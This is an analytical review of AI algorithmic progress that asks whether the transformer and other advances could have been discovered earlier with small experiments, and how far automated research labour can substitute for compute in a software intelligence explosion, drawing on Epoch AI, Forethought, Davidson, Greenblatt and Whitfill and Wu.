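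*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained only on text from before 1931. It suggests testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936. The published results cover a simpler task, writing short programs in a modern programming language after seeing a few examples. The 13-billion-parameter model solved some problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, it turned a program for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly with model size.

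It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Old documents can carry wrong dates or have modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their text, but the model still picked up some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model has information about events after its cutoff, its training data includes later text. A test about the transformer would need an even stricter filter, because a single misdated blog post could reveal the answer.

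A failure would also be hard to interpret, because models trained on old text are weaker than modern ones. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by ordinary scanning software as from human transcriptions. Text from before 2017 is much more plentiful, and much of it was digital from the start, so a model trained on text up to 2016 could be far more capable than one trained on text up to 1930. But it would still lack everything written since, including most of what today's models learn about how to do machine learning research.

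Two other methods avoid training a new model. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask modern models to solve them (*AInstein*). The models may still recognise a solution they have read. *InquiTree* (2026) instead tested AI agents on real research papers and found that they did worse on papers published after the models' training data ended. But AI systems can sometimes make new discoveries. 张 notes that in May 2026 one disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, largely by combining ideas already in the literature.

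By 2016, attention, residual connections and byte-pair encoding had all been published, so combining existing ideas might have been enough to invent the transformer. If a model with only text from 2016 or earlier could invent it, that would show the idea was within reach about a year early. To support the claim that it could have come five years early, the text would have to stop in 2012. The model would then also have to invent the missing parts, and someone would have to run its experiments on 2012 hardware.

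## Whether small experiments could have revealed the largest advances

A researcher who thought of the transformer in 2012 would probably have tried it on a small network first. Three questions would then have mattered: how much computation the transformer needs to be useful, how much a researcher needs to notice that it works, and whether small runs can predict its benefit in large ones. The answers can differ a lot for the same advance, though people often treat them as one question.

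The memory saved by multi-query attention, for example, matters most in large models, but researchers can calculate it on paper without training a network. A transformer has several attention heads, which pick out different connections in a text, and each head normally has its own record of the text so far. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one record, so a model with 32 heads needs 1/32 of the memory for these records.

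### What past discoveries cost

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations, including the transformer, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open language models of 2024, used in the initial training on text. He estimated the cost of each innovation's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. The table gives five examples.

| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
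|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation, 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads the memory for training over many chips, 2020 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

Nine of the 36 advances took almost no computation. Many of these do the same calculation as an older method more efficiently, so checking the result doesn't require training a whole model. But they can still need a lot of hardware. The tests of ZeRO used hardware almost 600 times as fast as the hardware used for the transformer, and a laboratory with one graphics card would have had no use for ZeRO.

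Among the innovations that took substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. Later ideas may not have needed larger experiments, since people with faster hardware tend to run larger experiments anyway. The computation used to train notable models grew faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so the experiments behind new ideas shrank by almost 40% a year relative to those training runs.

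Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited computing. About half used no more operations than GPT-2's training run, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Both limits are low by current standards. Eight H100s could perform GPT-2's 10²¹ operations in under four days, and in 2012 that much computation would have cost about $120,000. A well-funded university group in 2012 could have paid for the published experiments behind about half of these methods.

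Researchers might not have been able to think of the methods earlier, because many refine the transformer or solve problems that appeared only in later models. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, whether it saves 5% or 95% of the computation. If the innovations that needed the largest experiments were also the most valuable, the half that needed smaller experiments could account for much less than half of the progress.

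### Two changes behind most of the gains

Gundlach and colleagues replaced one part of a small modern transformer at a time with its older equivalent to measure each part's compute-equivalent gain. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

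They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the first version of their paper put the transformer's advantage at about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, so each tenfold increase in computation slightly more than doubled it. Extrapolating to the scale of training runs in 2017 gave an advantage of about 91-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues lowered to 77-fold in a revised version.

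This pattern arises if the errors of both networks fall as a power of computation, but with different exponents. Suppose that a transformer trained with T operations has an avoidable error of B·T^(−b), and that an LSTM trained with L operations has an avoidable error of A·L^(−a). Setting these equal shows how much computation the LSTM needs to match the transformer:

L/T = constant × T^(b/a − 1).

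If the exponents a and b are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If b is a third larger than a, the advantage grows about 2.2-fold whenever T grows tenfold, which is roughly what the experiments found. Refinements to the transformer since 2017 hardly changed its exponent, so they help about equally at every scale.

A 6-fold advantage is small compared with 91-fold, but larger than the gain from any of the later refinements. The type of graphics card that trained AlexNet, running at a quarter of its top speed, could perform 10¹⁵ operations in about 40 minutes and 10¹⁷ in three days. So a graduate student in 2012 had enough computing power to see a well-built transformer beat an LSTM.

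The student's first attempt might have been poorly built, though, and would have had to compete with an LSTM that people had spent years tuning. Suppose it achieved only a tenth of a well-built transformer's advantage. At 10¹⁵ operations, it would have been 0.6 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the student might have given up. At 10¹⁷, it would have been 2.8 times as efficient. Forethought uses this argument to show that growing compute makes scale-dependent advances easier to discover. On today's machines, even a very poor transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. But the student could have kept improving the design until it won the smaller test, so careful work can partly replace computation at this stage.

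That work might have taken a long time. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using stochastic gradient descent, an older rule for adjusting parameters, when the network processed more than 128 examples at a time. Adam, the rule most people use for transformers, dates from 2014.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch from OpenAI's 2020 rule for balancing model size against training text to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ operations, but the Chinchilla rule is more efficient at larger scales. Small experiments misled researchers in this case, and later studies traced OpenAI's error partly to the small size of its models. They also found that OpenAI's researchers had left some parameters out of their count and had used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate gradually rises, for runs of every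 size. More careful researchers might have avoided those two mistakes without more computing power.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of the gains at the scale of leading models in 2025 in the first version of the paper, and for 88% at the scale of 2023 in the revised version. These are shares of the logarithm of the total, because gains multiply. In the revised version, the transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, or about 1,300 together. The total is 3,360, so other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. The total excludes better training text because Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates too uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits later work with somewhat more, guessing that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 have contributed perhaps another factor of ten beyond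 the transformer's own gain.

### Measured progress without new discoveries

The gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule grow with scale, so much of the measured algorithmic progress came from larger training runs. In the first version of the paper, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Forethought reports that the rise would have been only 155-fold with computation held at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

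Most of the 155-fold rise also comes from the transformer. If its advantage grows as it did in the experiments, it reaches about 60-fold at 10¹⁸ operations, which leaves less than a threefold gain from everything else over eight years.

The measured rate also depends on which older method people use for comparison. If developers stopped looking for better methods and just trained a larger version of the same modern transformer each year, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, by Gundlach and colleagues' figures, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

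These large totals depend on extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Other estimates provide some support for the lower end of this extrapolation. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used published translation results to estimate that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ operations. For larger runs, the figures depend on the trend continuing, and small changes in the fitted exponents change them greatly. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper put the total gain up to 2023 at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure.

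The scale-dependent share could also be larger than they estimate. They treat mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale, reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

The overall rate of progress is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about threefold a year, assuming that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave a higher estimate, using a method that puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI collected these estimates along with others by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill,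 Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, with newer data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Even the higher estimates are weak evidence that researchers make discoveries quickly, because they include gains from running old ideas on larger machines. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a different kind of study with a similar ambiguity. The study analyzed 809 language models and found that scale explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. If a method helps only large models, an analysis like this may count its benefit as an effect of scale.

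### Where researchers first tested the largest advances

Sanderson and colleagues divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until people use a lot of computation. They tested several advances on small versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent ones, including FlashAttention, together gave up to a 3.5-fold gain. The researchers relied mostly on earlier research to classify the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

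Josephson, a co-author, used this study as the basis for his claim that the largest advances take the most compute to find. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a comment under Josephson's post, pointing out that the original papers on the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all used final runs of only about 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than the largest training runs of 2025. He thought the inventors had probably first seen the benefits in runs 5 to 100 times smaller than those. A laboratory with 100 graphics cards like those used to train AlexNet could have performed 10¹⁹ operations in about three days.

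Greenblatt also objected to the experimental evidence. The only compute-dependent advance he could find in the tests was multi-query attention, which had not reduced the network's errors. But multi-query attention is designed to save memory when the model writes text, a benefit the tests did not measure.

Sanderson and colleagues accept that people may first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. They classify an advance by the scale at which it brings its main benefit. So Greenblatt's examples count against Josephson's claim about discovery but are compatible with the finding that the largest benefits come at large scale.

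The largest advances are also unusual examples, as Greenblatt acknowledges. A large advance is easier to notice than a small one, so people are likely to find it earlier and with less computation. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold and only occasionally one of about 10-fold. Random variation between small runs could easily hide a 1.2-fold gain.

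Greenblatt considers the important question to be whether careful researchers can predict large-scale benefits from small runs. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁶ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. In a single test at 10¹⁶, the method would look like a failure. But a researcher who also tested it at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ would see its relative efficiency rise from an eighth to a quarter to a half. The two extra tests would add only 11% to the computation, and by extending the pattern, the researcher would predict a 128-fold advantage at 10²⁴.

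If the true growth were 1.8-fold per step instead of 2-fold, the advantage would be about 55-fold, which would still be well worth having. The method fails if the pattern changes at larger scales, or if the small runs contain a systematic error like the ones behind OpenAI's 2020 rule. Greenblatt thinks it quite plausible that today's companies' unpublished methods are harder to predict than the transformer was.

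Tom Davidson had also argued that researchers could extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that the experiments leading companies now call small can use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s can perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a day, three times as many as GPT-2's training took. Success with such experiments today is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory could have learned from the small experiments of 2012.

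### Methods that small tests misjudge

Some methods have almost no measurable effect in small experiments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Epoch AI suggests that using this method on a model as small as GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time, as would training such a model to reason. People could have had both ideas early, and in some cases did, but they needed larger models to see whether the ideas worked.

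Extrapolation is difficult here because researchers have no trend to extend if a model never solves a problem. They could look for rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts should succeed about ten times in 100,000, and the rate might rise in slightly larger models. But someone would have to suspect that the method would eventually work before paying for so many attempts. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends strongly on scale, but says nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

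Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. If 1,000 useless ideas each have a 10% chance of passing a small test, about 100 of them will pass, and researchers will need larger runs to rule them out. More researchers would produce more ideas to test, so they would need more of these larger runs.

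### Better training text

Changes to network designs may explain only part of the progress since 2019. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different. Much of the improvement may have come from better data.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better data. Developers have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on carefully processed text, some of it written by other models. Beren attributes even the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because better training text produced models good enough to earn some reward. But Beren also sees signs that new model designs and training rules have begun to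 contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that measured the gains from newer text and newer model recipes separately. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained networks on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text alone raised efficiency 12-fold on a set of fairly easy tests, and the newer recipes alone raised it 3.7-fold. Together, the 2025 recipe and text raised efficiency by about 1.57-fold a year. This amounts to 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate results would suggest.

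Better ways of choosing training text help small models immediately, so they are easier to discover early than designs whose benefits depend on scale. Greenblatt remarked that automated researchers could seemingly do much of this work by trial and error, training models on different text and comparing the results. With more labour, researchers might therefore have found good filters sooner, if they had enough raw text to filter.

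Some of the benefit of filtering text may fade at large scale, however. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot. A large model can also learn from lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm once there was enough computation. Small experiments may therefore overstate the benefit of filtering at the frontier, whereas they understated the benefit of the transformer.

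Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model, BERT, and took only 3% as much computation to train, but researchers had to train BERT first. An estimate that counts only the smaller model's computation would make it seem that researchers could have made this improvement on much older hardware.

### What an earlier discovery would have brought

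Early-invention estimates date when researchers could have found an advance, but its benefits may have come only years later. If a group had built a good transformer in 2012 and trained it with the same hardware and time as AlexNet, the run would have used about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, assuming a quarter of the hardware's top speed. The transformer would have been perhaps 45 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would have been a major advance in language processing. But it would have been far less capable than GPT-2, which was trained with about 2,500 times as much computation.

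By 2018, this imaginary field and the real one would both have had the transformer. If their computers were equally good, the imaginary field would have been ahead only because of what people had built on the transformer in the meantime and any extra investment the transformer had attracted. So discovering the transformer five years earlier would not have meant getting today's AI five years earlier.

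The Chinchilla rule and the training method for reasoning models would have helped even less if people had found them that early, since both are useful only with much larger training runs.

Compute-independent advances would have brought their full benefit as soon as researchers found them, but the known ones are fairly small. Sanderson and colleagues combined three of them and got at most a 3.5-fold gain. Ho and colleagues originally estimated algorithmic progress at threefold a year, so that gain equals a little over one year of progress, no matter how much earlier researchers could have found the three advances.

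## How far research labour can replace compute

If researchers can learn about large training runs from small ones, extra labour can make up for some missing compute. Forecasters use a production function to estimate how much. This is a formula from economics that gives the output of any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research labour, L, and research compute, C, and the output is the rate of software progress. All three are measured as multiples of today's values, so an output of 10 means AI software improves ten times as fast as it does now.

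### Two formulas for the rate of progress

The Cobb–Douglas formula raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

rate = L^a · C^b.

If a is 0.5, four times the labour doubles the rate, and 900 times the labour raises it 30-fold. This formula puts no ceiling on the rate, because enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines labour and compute this way. Kwa uses the same formula to combine code with all other research work, and sets the exponent for code to the share of time researchers spend coding.

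The other formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

rate = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas with both exponents equal to 0.5. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, the rate can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ), because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This ceiling is 32 when ρ is −0.2. At that ρ, 900 times the labour makes L^ρ 0.257. The average of 0.257 and 1 is 0.628, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a rate of about 10.

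| ρ | Twice the labour | 900 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.5) | 1.41 | 30 | 316 | none |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 17 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Someone who watched a company double its staff could hardly tell these cases apart. With 900 times the labour, the results differ 15-fold.

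Cobb–Douglas has no ceiling, but if a is one third, it gives a rate of 9.7 for 900 times the labour, about the same as CES with ρ at −0.2, which does have one. The ceiling matters more for whether progress can keep accelerating afterwards. The table also assumes that the copies never duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example of 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast, duplication reduces the useful increase in labour from 900-fold to 164-fold. The rates for ρ at 0, −0.2 and −0.4 then fall to about 13, 7 and 4.

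### Estimates from factories

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Researchers at Epoch AI borrowed an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. They thought such a strong limit on substitution would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

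Tom Davidson's note for Forethought on compute bottlenecks cites economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and the first column of the table shows how little such data can reveal about a 900-fold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

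Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while human firms need years or decades. This may be too optimistic, since finding out which new methods work could itself take many experiments. But the researchers could choose from several approaches, such as smaller experiments, better experimental designs and tools built around a finished model. They would need only one that used little compute and still had a lot of room for improvement.

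More efficient algorithms would also make experiments cheaper, so the supply of experiments could grow even if the supply of chips did not.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he judged a ceiling below 10 implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He acknowledges that a sceptic could reject that judgment. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI developers could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Effective training compute counts gains from better software as if they were extra computation.

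### What the years since AlexNet imply

Ryan Greenblatt thought that even this gave the CES formula too much credit. He imagined a world with our computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the speed of a typical AI company employee. Bob could use the formula, with ρ at −0.4, to calculate that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times as fast. Yet real AI companies already make progress far more than a few times as fast as Bob would.

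Davidson replied that Bob would be wrong to weight labour and compute equally, because he could not use the chips he already had and more would be worth nothing to him. Companies today pay heavily for both chips and top researchers, which suggests that neither input is yet a hard limit.

Greenblatt's historical argument is harder to answer. Since AlexNet in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while labour on leading AI systems has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4, one of these inputs should have become almost useless at some point.

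Suppose research labour has grown 3,000-fold since 2012. If labour and compute were in balance in 2012, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that 900 times more of it would speed up progress about 550-fold, the opposite of what a sceptic expects. If they are in balance today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only 1%.

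In the second case, extra labour could have produced almost no early inventions. But much of the transformer's delay seems to have come from missing ideas that people could have tested on the computers of 2012, so the transformer's history is some evidence against combining a ρ of −0.4 with a balance today. Doubling the researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 8% with a ρ of −0.2, and by 41% with Cobb–Douglas. Early-invention estimates are therefore some evidence about ρ, although they concern a few advances and the formula describes the whole field.

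Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple formula and moved his estimate of ρ closer to 0. But he suggested that the scarce input might be near-frontier experiments. If a company's total compute is C_t and its largest training run takes C_f, the number of experiments it can run at 1% of that size is

E = 100 · C_t / C_f.

A company with five times the compute of its largest run can do 500 experiments that each use 1% of that run's compute. If its total compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do only 500. Davidson guessed that the number of such experiments, E, had fallen slightly over the past decade, while labour had grown about 100-fold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. A tenfold rise in labour relative to experiments is compatible with a ρ of −0.4. At that value, if labour and experiments were in balance a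 decade ago, doubling labour now would still speed up progress by about 20%.

This version also explains why companies spend so much on chips. Greenblatt had pointed out that under the simple formula, they should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, which they do not. If they need near-frontier experiments, they have to buy more compute to keep running the same number of experiments.

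In his own note, Davidson raises the objection that if near-frontier experiments were the main limit and had become rarer, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. One reader replied that these experiments need not have become rarer within each company. A company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the largest run. Davidson thought the largest runs had taken up a growing share of companies' chips, but he was not confident. Growth in labour could also have hidden the effect of a shortage of experiments.

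Greenblatt's other objection was the slow-company argument, with a company of slow-thinking aliens in place of SlowCorp. Davidson answered that such aliens would have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. He conceded that extra compute would probably help even the aliens, because they could use it to search through many designs automatically. He thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

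It is also unclear which frontier matters. The published transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, thousands of times fewer than DeepMind used to train AlphaGo Zero in the same year. But the largest of them used about a sixth as much computation as an earlier translation system, so it was near the frontier for machine translation. The transformer fits Davidson's version if researchers need experiments close to the largest run for the same task, but it is a counterexample if they need experiments close to the largest run of any kind.

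### What AI companies' spending implies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used estimates of each company's headcount, wages and training compute, and of the rental price of its chips.

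Whitfill and Wu's method assumes that companies buy the cheapest combination of labour and compute for a given amount of research. Over the period they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to labour. If companies can easily replace researchers with chips, they should have increased their compute per employee by more than the relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58, which means that each halving of the relative price of compute led to about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily, and there is no ceiling on how much research additional labour can produce with a fixed amount of compute.

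When near-frontier experiments replaced compute in the model, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

The estimate reverses because each operation became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The largest training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so experiments near that scale required more spending. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute throughout. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else, but if they spend a larger share on it as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

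The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also means that training compute, an explanatory variable in the second regression, is always three times the research compute that the regression is meant to explain. The estimate of σ then depends mainly on how headcounts happened to change.

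The totals also look too low. One reader calculated that the research compute attributed to OpenAI for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the estimate of σ would still hold if the size of the error were unrelated to relative prices.

The contrast holds in most of the paper's checks. When Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, σ was 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for near-frontier experiments. But when they calculated compute prices differently, σ for raw compute fell to 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it is below 1 rather than above it. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a ceiling of around 300, although the margin of error for σ includes values slightly above 1.

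Companies may not be buying the cheapest combination of researchers and chips. Another reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18%, yet the company spends more on chips. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, those guesses imply that it would minimise costs by spending about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Fast-growing companies may be unable to hire good people as quickly as they can rent chips, which would make their spending a poor guide to how well one input replaces the other.

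In an online discussion of their results, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version. They argued that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate so much, but they said this argument was far from conclusive.

Whether a software intelligence explosion can happen depends heavily on σ. The earlier condition for acceleration, that r is above 1, is enough only if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, as in Cobb–Douglas, r times labour's share of research effort must be above 1. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu found that an explosion would need software that improved explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition they considered fairly implausible.

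They later accepted that an explosion is possible even with σ below 1 if better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as well as allowing more automated researchers to run. Both inputs would then grow together. This argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because developers normally use more efficient algorithms to train more capable models, and the experiments have to keep pace with those models. For the argument to hold, developers would have to stop advancing the frontier for a while and work on reducing the compute needed for models of the same ability.

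Even without a ceiling, fixed compute can prevent an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute about two thirds of the weight in research effort because it accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With that weighting, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold, so r was slightly below 1. If compute is fixed, only labour's one-third share of effort can grow, and r falls to about 0.3.

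If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, r falls from 2 to about 0.7. Eth and Davidson double r to account for gains in ability, which would raise it to about 1.3. The conclusion therefore depends on labour's share and on two disputed factors, the growth rate of efficiency and this doubling.

### What researchers expect

Researchers' own guesses don't require spending data, but few people have given any. The five people Forethought interviewed in March 2024 estimated how long various amounts of progress would take with 900 times the labour. The table shows their answers converted to speedup factors.

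| Interviewee | For 3 years of progress | For 10 years of progress | For another amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | | | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | | | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | |

The fourth interviewee expected a burst followed by slower progress, which resembles the independent-lag model. The first and fifth expected the speedup to grow. They all pictured a company whose compute kept growing at its usual rate and that had extra chips to run the AI workers, so they would probably have given lower answers for fixed compute.

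The interviewees disagreed even more about ways around a shortage of compute. Their estimates of the speedup from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, and their estimates for running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. One said that allocating people and chips better would hardly matter, while another thought it could speed up a project 10- to 100-fold. One who expected a large gain suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could greatly improve the average. Another thought that competent people already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow.

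The average guess of the five informed people amounts to a 10-fold software speedup, which CES gives with 900 times the labour when ρ is −0.2. An overall speedup of 2 implies a ρ of about −0.5, and an overall speedup of 20 implies a software speedup above the 30-fold that Cobb–Douglas gives. The five guesses therefore cover almost the whole range in dispute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe what appears to be the survey that Patel mentioned to Besiroglu and Erdil. Their forecast accompanies AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, not a thirtieth. Their median answer was 60% of their usual speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 40% because researchers at leading companies use more compute, then extrapolated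 to 22% for a thirtieth.

By this estimate, researchers who think 30 times as fast would progress 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7 times as fast, compared with the tenfold speedup that Patel's figure implied. Without the reduction from 60% to 40%, extending the same pattern would give a speedup of about 14 times. The reduction halves the result, and no survey directly supports it.

The same six people expected ten times as much compute to make them only 18% faster. In an informal Twitter poll, the median answer from 185 respondents was between 1.2 and 2 times faster. So cutting compute seems to slow researchers down more than adding it speeds them up, as a formula with a negative ρ predicts. But Erdil's objection applies here too, since each respondent was imagining a change only to their own compute.

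Kokotajlo and Lifland used their figure of 7 to forecast the software speedup from automated researchers as good as the best human ones. They multiplied it by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for their higher ability, then reduced the result because copies of the same AI might share blind spots. This gave a speedup of 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. They based the factor for ability on guesses by eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median guess was that a company where everyone was as good as its best employee would progress 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone was average.

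Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied separate guesses for each way that automated researchers could help, such as finding bugs and stopping experiments early. They got 417, which they rejected as too high. Each guess may have seemed reasonable alone, but the benefits probably overlap. For example, having fewer bugs saves no time on an experiment that researchers decide not to run.

### Coding labour and research taste

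The AI Futures Project later treated coding and judgment separately. In its model, research effort is the product of experiment throughput and research taste. Throughput is the amount of experimental work a company gets done, and research taste is its skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

Throughput follows a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula that combines coding labour and experiment compute, with a median ρ of −0.155. Even unlimited coding labour could raise research effort only about 15-fold, though the model builders' 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to about 200. Compute does not cap the gains from research taste in this way, because a company that chooses experiments three times as informative makes three times as much progress on the same chips.

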